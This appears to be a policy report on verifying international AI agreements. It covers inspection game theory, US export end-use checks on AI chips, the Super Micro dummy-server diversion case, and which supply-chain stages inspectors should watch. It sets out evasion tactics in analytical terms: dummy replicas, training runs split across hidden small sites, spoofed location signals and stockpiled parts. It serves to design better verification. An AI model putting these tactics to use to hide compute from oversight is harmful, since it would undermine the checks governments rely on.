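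Inspectors have to keep the draw secret. A violator who learned which six sites had been drawn could use a fab that was left out and do the full harm of 10, unless all four fabs had been drawn. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) argues more generally that randomising helps a defender only because the attacker responds to the odds rather than to the current draw.

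Publishing the odds of inspection can even help. In an AI agreement, one side's loss would not equal the other's gain, because both would probably prefer compliance to a violation that inspectors catch. Inspectors would also like to save money, so if every owner complied, a budget committee would be tempted to cut visits, and owners could then start breaking the rules again. This is why violations never disappear completely in the basic game. It is also why heavier penalties lead to fewer inspections rather than fewer violations, a result that Kolokoltsov and colleagues attribute to Tsebelis.

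Inspectors can escape this cycle by committing in advance to the odds of a visit. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses an inspector who has a fixed number of visits to make over a longer series of periods. If the inspector announces the odds for each period and can't back out, the owner's best response is to obey the rules while any visits remain and break them freely after the last one.

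Suppose that inspectors can visit a site once in four quarters, and that the penalty for a detected violation equals the gain from a successful one. In von Stengel's solution, the visit has a 20% chance of falling in each of the first three quarters and a 40% chance of falling in the last. A late visit is more likely because the owner can violate without being caught once the visit is over. Even so, the owner can expect 60% of the gain, mostly by waiting for the inspectors to leave.

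A separate draw each quarter, with a 25% chance of a visit, would leave the owner with only 50%. It would also average one visit a year, though inspectors might come four times or not at all. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency and use a public randomising device instead of fixing the number of visits. A yearly quota such as New START's has the weakness he describes: a country that has received its last visit knows it is safe until the new year. An AI agreement could reduce the problem by fixing the number of visits per quarter for a whole country and including every site in each draw, even those just inspected.

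### What happened when inspectors were predictable

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a field experiment in Chile that compared predictable inspections with unpredictable ones. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, an overfished species, every September. The experimenters worked with the government to vary how inspectors visited fish markets, and had researchers pose as shoppers to see who was still selling hake. Inspections reduced illegal sales but didn't end them. Predictable visits became less effective over time, as sellers learned the schedule and moved their sales to other days and markets.

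Frequent visits worked less well than occasional ones. The sellers learned something from each visit about how the inspectors worked. Some hid the fish and sold it only on request. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018), an earlier version of the study, adds that sellers put hake on ice and said they had caught it in August, when that was still legal.

A government hiding AI chips would be far better able to study the inspectors than a fishmonger is, although inspectors counting wafers would be harder to fool. In the formula, d would fall with every visit that followed the same routine, so inspectors should vary what they examine as well as when they come. The finding that fewer visits can work better calls for more caution, because it depends on how quickly sellers in one market learned to avoid fines.

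The number of violations that inspectors find is also a poor measure of success, because inspections that deterred every violation would find none. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of ticket checks on public transport, explains that uniformed inspectors should deter more passengers from travelling without a ticket, while plainclothes inspectors may catch more of those who do. Inspectors of AI sites might get some of both benefits by publishing the odds of an inspection and arriving unannounced.

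### Where the assumptions could fail

**Known values.** Under the weighted draw, small mistakes in the scores raise the expected harm only a little. If the harm from a violation at a packaging plant were really 9 rather than 6, the six-visit plan would leave an expected harm of 5.8, compared with 5.3 for a plan based on the right figure. Large mistakes are worse, because the six-visit plan would never inspect a data centre with a score of 2, even if it contained a secret packaging line that should score 9.

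**A complete list.** Suppose the violator could use a hidden site where v is 5. Six visits to the listed sites would reduce the expected harm there to 3.9, but the violator would use the hidden site instead. About four visits would bring the listed sites down to 5, and the other two would add no protection. The inspectors should spend that time looking for the hidden site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests asking the suppliers of data-centre equipment, because data centres need many specialised components besides chips.

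**Independent sites.** Most inspection games assume that each owner decides separately. Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015), in *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, model a large number of owners who respond to how much cheating there is around them. Under an AI agreement, a government might direct all the sites in its country. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* warns that a government could make several companies each contribute a few chips to a forbidden training run, so that inspectors who checked one company would see only a small part of the run.

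Under the proposal, inspectors would treat all the world's chips as one pool and sample from it. With 10 million chips, catching a run of about 10^25 operations would take 77,200 samples a year, 100 times as many as for a single owner with 100,000 chips. According to the paper, an agency about the size of the IAEA could feasibly do this, but only for the largest runs.

Deterrence also depends on how likely other governments are to punish the violations that inspectors find. If they punish only half of them, a penalty of 30 deters no better than a penalty of 15 that is always imposed. In the example, the number of visits needed to deter violations everywhere rises from 5.2 to 9.2. North Korea's refusal of a special inspection in 1993 shows that finding a problem may not lead to a penalty that changes a government's mind.

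The penalty also has to come in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a secret restart began, the faster it would close the gap. In the main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. By month 19, the monitoring needed to deter a secret restart would cost more than the agreement was worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring would postpone that point to month 32.

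Gan's figures come from an invented scenario, but they show why the yearly chance of a visit can be misleading. A fab with a 61% chance of a visit during the year has only about a 30% chance of one in any six months. If a violation needs just six months to succeed, inspectors should use the lower figure to judge whether their visits will deter it.

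## How are AI chip sites chosen for export checks today?

American officials already visit foreign companies to check on exported AI chips. These visits, called end-use checks, are the closest existing practice to inspecting AI hardware, although they enforce American export controls rather than an agreement on AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs them for AI chips and many other products with both civilian and military uses.

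The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes some checks before it grants an export licence, but most after the goods have shipped. In the year to September 2025, it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 54 of them before a licence, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The report does not give a figure for checks on AI chips, and no other public figure appears to exist.

### How BIS chooses whom to visit

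BIS issues a targeting strategy each year. Its specialists search shipping, licensing and intelligence records for exports that look risky, and supervisors approve their choices. Officers then arrange the visits with embassies, foreign governments and companies. The choice depends heavily on the specialists' judgement because BIS does not use a lottery like the one for chemical plants.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined how export checks were chosen in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 for goods that might end up in Russia or Belarus. Eight specialists chose the checks. Most did not say whether they used the official criteria, and one was not familiar with the criteria. One searched transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. None made a risk assessment. They sifted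 through millions of shipping records, largely by hand, because their software could not combine data from different sources or suggest candidates for checks.

BIS may choose its AI chip checks more carefully, but auditors found similar problems in a 2020 audit that was not limited to Russia and Belarus.

Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, BIS rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable, meaning there were signs of a violation. It rated the other 94 unverified because officers could not complete them. BIS cited the almost 20% that were not favourable as evidence that the checks worked. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison with randomly chosen checks. If random visits would have found problems at 2% of buyers, the specialists did ten times better than chance, but if random visits would also have found problems at 20%, the specialists' research did not improve the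 selection.

The Inspector General also wanted BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary number would push staff to rush. BIS also loses some of the information from its visits. Specialists are supposed to put every unverified buyer on a watch list, so that later licence applications get a closer look, but they never added 15 of the 94 buyers and took more than a year to add another 23.

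### How many officers there are, and where they can go

Officers posted abroad made about 88% of the 1,840 checks, or roughly 1,620. BIS had 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). That is about 135 checks per officer a year, or less than two working days per check, including travel and paperwork. Chemical inspectors spend about eight inspector-days on a plant, so most end-use checks are probably closer to screening than to in-depth inspection.

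The number of officers is growing. In written testimony for Congress, *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler (2026) put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25 and asked for money to raise it to 65. He also wanted to increase the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The figure of 25 may include new or unfilled posts, because in February a member of Congress had put the number of officers at only 11 (New Kerala, 2026).

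China is the best-documented case of restricted access. An advocacy group cited reports that BIS had only two inspection officers for the whole country, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025). In 2023 BIS put 31 parties in China on its Unverified List because nobody had scheduled their checks in time, according to Senate testimony by Kurland (2024). Exporters must take extra precautions when dealing with anyone on that list. At the February 2026 hearing, BIS's head of enforcement, David Peters, said he had "not yet seen evidence" of long delays in China, but agreed that a year's delay would be unreasonable. BIS does not appear to publish a list of governments that restrict its checks.

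Access in China became more important in January 2026, when the United States began reviewing licence applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips there case by case. Kessler confirmed in July that Chinese firms had bought some, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). Buyers must accept limits on resale and on remote use by others. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, doubt that American officials can enforce these limits well, because a buyer can redirect chips after import and a shell company can hide who is using them.

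### What an officer can establish

An officer can check that the buyer exists and occupies the address on the export papers. In one case from the audit, a supposed recipient had no premises in Hong Kong. An officer can also see whether the goods are there and compare their serial numbers with the shipping records. Even without serial numbers, a quick look may show that a building is far too small for the chips it supposedly holds.

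Finding every chip in place is weak evidence that the chips will stay there, because the owner could move them as soon as the officer leaves. There are so few officers that a second visit might be years away. A missing chip can also be hard to interpret, because the owner may have sold it legally or sent it for repair.

Better records would help with both problems. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that BIS knows how many chips exporters have shipped to a buyer, but usually not how many the buyer still has. Some data centres that BIS has approved in advance must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. If BIS required this of every large buyer, officers could compare two reports and ask about any chips that had left in between.

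### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian company that builds AI servers, with conspiring to divert to China about $2.5 billion of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. According to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*, prosecutors say the three arranged sales to a company in Southeast Asia, knowing it would pass the servers on through brokers. At the time, exporters did not need a licence to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, so BIS would have had no licence application to examine before a sale to one of those countries.

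A Commerce Department officer came to inspect some of the servers in December 2025. The indictment alleges that the servers were already in China and that one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, had helped set out dummies in their place, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The dummies were non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial numbers.

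Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to defraud the United States and obstruct justice, and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, pleaded not guilty, and the court set the trial for 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was still a fugitive in October. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

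BIS sent an officer to the right site, whatever led it there, but the visit itself was weak. The published accounts do not make clear whether the dummies fooled the officer, and investigators may already have been suspicious, since the charges followed only three months later. Shorter notice would make this kind of deception harder but would not rule it out, because a company that has already shipped its servers to China can keep replicas ready for an inspection.

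Checking individual chips would be a stronger defence. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking the serial numbers on labels first, then switching on a chip and having it prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Testing one server is enough if every server in a warehouse is a dummy, but if only a tenth are, inspectors would have to test 22 chosen at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors should choose the servers themselves, since the owner would pick ones that work.

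The servers in this case were supposedly in storage, which would explain why none of them was running. AI chips lose value quickly, so a company that leaves many of them in boxes for months should be a higher priority for inspection. Inspectors could insist on taking a few stored servers somewhere with power to test them.

### Private auditors and near-term checks

Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that could start within about a year without a large increase in government staff. BIS-accredited private auditors, BIS itself or, in some cases, the exporters could do many of these checks. No system for accrediting auditors exists yet.

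| Check | How inspectors would choose | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Sites by risk and past compliance, then chips at random | High, mostly for staff | Needs access to the site; dummies |
| Live video | Sites that raised concerns earlier or cannot easily be visited | Lower than a visit | Faked or staged video |
| Request to return a chip | Chips at random from a central register | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
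| Location signal | All equipped chips that are running | Under $1 million for software, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | Cannot see chips in transit or storage |

BIS's budget request works out at about $480,000 a year for each additional enforcement post, which gives a very rough idea of what visits cost. At that rate, a visit would cost about $3,600 if an officer made 135 short checks a year, or about $15,000 if the officer spent eight days on each site. Posts abroad probably cost more than the average, and a large data centre could take much longer than eight days.

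Location signals are cheap enough to use for screening. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within five milliseconds of the server sending the message, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. A slow reply is much less informative, because the message may have taken a long route. Someone could also fake a chip's location by taking over one of the trusted servers.

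Nvidia is developing such a system for its Blackwell chips. Tang and Tran report that experts they consulted expected locations to be accurate to within a few hundred miles, which could cause false alarms near borders but would still help officials decide where to look. Avellar and Grunewald propose checking these signals first, using video when something looks wrong, and reserving visits for high-risk exports and unresolved cases. This is one of the clearest screening rules proposed for AI hardware, but it would need an extra rule for chips that send no signal, such as those in stored servers.

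The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

With return requests, BIS would choose chips, so it wouldn't need to choose sites. It would draw serial numbers from a register and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office. If owners in one country had registered 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them were missing, BIS would need about 230 requests for a 90% chance of asking for at least one missing chip.

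Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, since one study of a computing centre found that about nine in every 2,000 such chips already need replacing each year. They suggest starting in places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, where they see a high risk of diversion. The deadline is not foolproof, because a courier could fly a single chip from southern China to Bangkok in a few hours, but someone who had diverted thousands would have to be ready to do this for any of them.

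A private auditor paid by the exporter has a reason to avoid upsetting the exporter's customers, and an exporter that checks its own customers has a stronger one. BIS could limit this problem by assigning auditors to sites itself and re-inspecting a few of the sites they had passed. Government inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. In a study of firearms exports, the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that staff of the International Trade Administration carry out some end-use checks. That agency's main job is to promote American exports, and neither it nor BIS had guidance on keeping potentially conflicting duties apart.

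Foreign consent is harder to secure because the buyer's government can keep the auditor out even if the exporter makes access a condition of sale. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that following chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, and that a register covering resales may not be feasible everywhere. Tang and Tran warn that heavier monitoring also adds to other countries' fears of espionage and gives them another reason to use their own chips.

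### What an agreement would change

Much of BIS's leverage comes from its control over future sales. A company that refuses a check can lose access to American chips, but this threat is weaker if it can buy from Huawei instead. Under an agreement between governments, refusing an inspection could itself be a violation by the host government. The agreement would also set the notice period, the number of visits and what the host may keep hidden from inspectors, so officers would not have to negotiate access for each visit.

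The list of sites would also be different under an agreement with China. BIS can track only goods that American export rules cover, which leaves out most chips that Chinese companies make for themselves and all chips in data centres in the United States. An agreement would presumably have to include both, and American companies would have to admit foreign inspectors.

Inspectors under an agreement would also have owners' declarations to check against exporters' sales records, which BIS mostly lacks.

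Avellar and Grunewald see export checks as a chance to try out methods for a later agreement. BIS could use the checks to measure how often a visit detects a violation. Any plan for spreading inspections across sites needs this number, and nobody has measured it for AI chips. For example, BIS could arrange with a cooperative data centre to hide a few dummy servers among the real ones, then count how many the auditors notice.

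## Which stage of the supply chain deserves the most inspections?

Among the factories, advanced packaging plants probably deserve the most inspection, with lighter checks at logic and memory fabs. But at the start of an agreement, data centres would probably need more inspectors than all the factories together, because they would already hold millions of chips. Nobody has tested either judgement.

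### The case for the narrowest stage

Most AI chips need processor dies, HBM and advanced packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits how many new chips anyone can make:

New chips ≤ the smallest of: dies ÷ dies per chip; HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip; packaging capacity

If inspectors could fully account for the plants at one of the three stages, they would know the maximum output without visiting the other two. The obvious choice is the stage with the fewest and most recognisable plants. Koopmanschap and Barten add that because this stage has so few plants, governments could halt production if monitoring failed.

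On those grounds, inspectors should choose logic fabs. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabs that matter for AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* refers to dozens of highly advanced fabs, but either number is small. However, even an easily found fab can be hard to audit, because nearly nine-tenths of advanced dies go to customers other than the four largest AI chip designers. Inspectors can count complete AI chips at a packaging plant, but they may never learn that a small undeclared plant exists.

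Inspectors can cover the weaknesses of each stage by inspecting both fabs and packaging plants. A hidden packaging plant still needs dies and HBM, so inspectors at the fabs could check that these parts go only to declared packagers. If somebody stockpiled parts before the agreement, inspectors at declared packaging plants might notice when the parts arrived.

A made-up example shows why inspectors should not put everything into one stage. Suppose that their whole budget buys a 90% chance of catching a diversion at a single stage. Divided equally, it buys 55% at each of the three stages. Alternatively, it buys 75% at packaging and 45% at each kind of fab. If the checks are independent, the chances of catching the violator are:

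| Where the violator gets its chips | Logic fabs only | Packaging only | Equal effort | Mostly packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New parts, declared packaging plant | 90% | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| Stockpiled parts, declared packaging plant | 0% | 90% | 55% | 75% |
| New parts, hidden packaging plant | 90% | 0% | 80% | 70% |
| Stockpiled parts, hidden packaging plant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A violator who knows the plan will pick the route with the lowest chance of detection. Excluding the last route, which defeats every plan, that chance is 70% if inspectors favour packaging, 55% if they divide their effort equally and zero if they watch only one stage. The best split depends on these numbers, but a plan that ignores two stages will always have a gap.

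### Old stocks, older processes and outsiders

Chips that are already finished do not pass through these plants again, so even perfect control of production would not affect them. Stocks of parts are a smaller problem if governments declare them at the start.

A country could also use an older process. Nvidia's V100, which TSMC began making on a 12-nanometre process in 2017, does about an eighth as many operations per second as an H100. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 80,000 V100s, which would draw 24 megawatts instead of 7. A violator who avoided the advanced fabs would therefore need a much more conspicuous data centre. The V100 also uses HBM and CoWoS, so inspectors at those stages could still detect its production.

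Some AI chips need neither high-bandwidth memory (HBM) nor advanced packaging. Groq, an American chip designer, put all the memory for its first AI chip on the processor die and had it made on a 14-nanometre process. Groq designed the chip to run finished models rather than train new ones, so it would be a poor substitute in a large training run. But an agreement that controlled only HBM and advanced packaging would encourage designs like this, and many more fabs can make them.

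Plants outside the agreement matter less if they need parts made by members. A packaging plant in a non-member country would still need HBM, and members could refuse to sell it any. So the case for inspecting the narrowest stage most still holds when some countries stay out, as long as members control every plant at one essential stage.

### Following chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart devote an appendix to the case for tracking chips rather than data centres. They first consider a government splitting one training run across many sites. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each, and the government could probably afford this even if it added 30% to the cost. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a government could hide such sites. That is plausible, but the public test of satellite detection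 can't settle it, because it included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

They also argue that chips are closer than data centres to what an agreement would regulate. In 2024, more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres went to work other than AI. That share has presumably fallen since, but inspectors who visited every data centre would still enter many with no AI chips, including some that governments consider secret. The last argument is that there are few fabs, and inspectors could start tracking every new chip there.

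The main objection is that this method starts too late for chips that have already left the factory. At recent growth rates, the world will have roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and if 1% of them escaped registration, 500,000 would be unmonitored. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. New production could shrink that share, but the missing chips would still be just as useful to a violator.

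Koopmanschap and Barten reply that if inspectors control all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. But any chips that search missed could keep working for years. In one computing centre, only about nine in every 2,000 chips needed replacing each year, and at that rate 98% would still work after five years. Owners usually retire chips before they fail because better ones come out, but that would happen less often if the agreement slowed chip development.

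Searching for old chips also relies on records as much as on inspecting buildings. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. In their judgement, supply-chain tracking is very useful to international inspectors for clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or more, while satellite images are very useful only for clusters of 10,000 or more. Under their ambitious schedule, governments would have every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years.

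Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should track both chips and data centres but rely more on the chips, even though their appendix is titled "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers". That seems right for new chips. For old ones, a sales record may identify only the first buyer, and somebody then has to find the building where the chips are.

### Several layers instead of one strong stage

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a more general reason not to depend on a single stage. A violator will look for the weakest part of the system, so the overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance of detecting it there. For example, doubling inspections at fabs would not help detect a forbidden training run on declared chips in a declared data centre.

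This is why each of the paper's six layers is meant to check compliance on its own. Three depend on people, such as whistleblowers, one uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached to the chips. One of the device-based layers would include tracking a random sample of chips from factory to destruction to prevent hidden clusters. The paper rates inspections of suspected hidden sites as only a supplement, because inspectors would struggle to find a well-concealed data centre or a training run spread over many small ones.

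This is a good argument against making site selection the centre of an agreement, but the alternatives are not ready. The paper says the chip and device layers need substantial research before governments could trust them. The three layers that depend on people are available now, but they are probably less independent of each other than they look, because a government that can keep a small, loyal team quiet may defeat all three. Until the technology improves, inspectors would have to rely on site visits more than the paper recommends.

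### Matching the method to the stage

How often inspectors need to be present depends on how quickly a violator could use whatever goes missing. A fab finishes its logic wafers about ten weeks before the chips ship. Inspectors who visited monthly and found wafers missing would still have around six weeks to look for the dies before anybody could turn them into working chips. Regular visits with random wafer samples should therefore be enough at most fabs.

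Inspectors have much less time to catch violations once chips are finished. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which 10,000 H100s could reach in just over a day and 1,000 in about 12 days. A banned run could therefore start and finish between monthly visits to a data centre. Packaging plants have the same problem, because chips that leave unrecorded could be running within days. Permanent monitoring suits both kinds of site better than periodic visits.

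Permanent monitoring is practical at packaging plants because there are few of them. The missile plant at Votkinsk had up to 30 resident monitors. At that level, 20 packaging plants would need up to 600 monitors, while a thousand data centres would need up to 30,000. The United States posts only two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the same staffing would require a more realistic 2,000 inspectors for the data centres. Cameras and seals could reduce the number further. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

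Random sampling of chips suits shipments and smaller declared data centres, where permanent staff would cost too much. Challenge inspections are for suspected undeclared sites at any stage of the supply chain.

In the table, E marks evidence, meaning a published estimate, a test or a documented case. J marks a judgement.

| Stage | Approximate number of sites | Recognisability | Suitable method | What it would miss |
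|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic fabs | Under 20 to a few dozen (E) | High (J) | Regular visits and random wafer samples (J) | Dies made before the agreement (E) |
| HBM plants | About ten campuses, plus CXMT's plants (E) | High as memory plants, low as HBM plants (J) | Regular visits, wafer samples and delivery checks (J) | Stockpiled HBM and chips that don't use it (E) |
| Advanced packaging | Perhaps 10 to 30 for AI chips, among hundreds of packagers (J) | Low if small and undeclared (J) | Permanent monitoring of output and exits (J) | Hidden packaging lines (J) |
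| Server assembly and shipping | No published count | Low (J) | Random checks of chip numbers (J) | Shipments with false papers (E) |
| Data centres above 10 megawatts | 335 to 1,325 in 2023 (E) | High (E) | Permanent monitoring (J) | Chips that never entered a declared site (J) |
| Smaller data centres | Most of the 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts in 2023 (E) | Low (E, from a very small test) | Random samples; challenge inspections if undeclared (J) | Most well-hidden sites (J) |

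Most of the numbers and some of the gaps are based on evidence, but the number of packaging plants and every choice of method are judgements. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates data-centre inspections as technically ready and fab inspections as needing significant work. According to the paper, verifying that a fab has shut down is easier than inspecting one that is still running. If governments banned new AI chips, inspectors would only have to confirm that closed fabs stayed closed, leaving them more time to inspect data centres.

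### How the 2025 draft treaty divides the work

Scher and colleagues would monitor every stage of the supply chain. Inspectors would start at the HBM and logic fabs and track new chips until they reached a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's technical body would approve each transfer of chips, and inspectors could watch it.

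Data centres would get the closest attention. Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would face continuous checks, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and re-running some of the declared work. If these checks could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* likewise argues for inspectors who work alongside the staff of data centres and AI laboratories and can question them. This should work well at known sites, but resident inspectors cannot monitor undeclared ones.

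For undeclared sites, the draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. The host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and other governments could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. As written, either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The draft partly makes up for the veto by giving both countries all the inspection results to compare with their own intelligence.

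Cost is a serious objection. The draft does not estimate how many inspectors it would need or divide them between factories and data centres. Two inspectors at each of 10,000 sites would mean 20,000 people, several times the staff of the IAEA. Moving clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents into larger facilities would reduce the number of inspectors, but somebody would have to pay for the move. The owners would keep their chips and use them remotely. The researchers consider this a modest burden because cloud customers already work that way, though a company with confidential data might disagree.

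Sovereignty affects who inspects. AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, argues that two countries can manage to inspect each other but that hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate. A neutral inspectorate would solve this, and its findings would be harder for governments to dismiss as political. In the treaties that AMC Insights examined, all ten promises not to interfere with other countries' satellites and similar monitoring came from two-country agreements. The draft would extend that promise to every member. Scher and colleagues cite similar wording in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which many countries have joined but has never come into force.

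Commercial secrecy is another reason to put more inspectors at packaging plants than at fabs. An inspector inside a logic fab could learn how it achieves its yields and what Apple or Qualcomm plans to sell next. One who counts finished chips at a packaging plant would learn how many each customer is buying, which is sensitive but less useful to a rival chipmaker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that companies and governments may trust inspectors from an outside body more than a rival's, but that such a body would lack a major power's intelligence resources. As a possible compromise, it suggests that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

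### What would change the answer

Packaging and memory plants are already spreading. If the number of packaging plants that matter grew from 20 to 60, resident teams of 30 would require 1,800 monitors, and the inspectorate would need the consent of more host governments. It would then make sense to replace resident teams with cameras and random visits at the smaller plants, and to move some inspectors back to the logic fabs, because it is harder to build more of those. To slow the spread, the draft treaty would require the Executive Council to approve every sale of AI chipmaking equipment by consensus, even between members.

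In China, inspectors should probably give CXMT's memory plants at least as much attention as the packagers, because memory currently seems to limit Huawei's output more than anything else. The case for focusing on memory will weaken as CXMT expands. If China stayed outside the agreement, inspections of TSMC and its partners would limit only the chips that China buys or smuggles from abroad. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by making China a founding member, but inspectors would then have two supply chains to audit.

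The hardest change to handle is that a given capability needs less computing power over time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that each year better algorithms reduce the computing power needed about threefold, and new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt. Together, these trends would shrink a 10-megawatt training site to about 2 megawatts after one year and less than half a megawatt after two. If production controls kept new chips away from the violator, only the algorithms would improve, and the site would still need about 1.1 megawatts after two years. Inspecting factories could therefore help keep hidden data centres recognisable for longer.

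Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to keep working however few chips are needed to pose a danger. In principle it should, since each chip has its own number, but inspectors would have to check more chips. In the earlier example of return requests, about 230 checks gave a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip when 1% of 100,000 were missing. If a ninth as many missing chips would be dangerous, inspectors would need about 2,000 checks for the same chance.

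Eventually, site inspections will not be enough, whichever sites inspectors choose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing an idea at full scale still takes far more chips, so inspectors might catch a violator at that point. To detect earlier work, an agreement that restricts research would have to depend mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.
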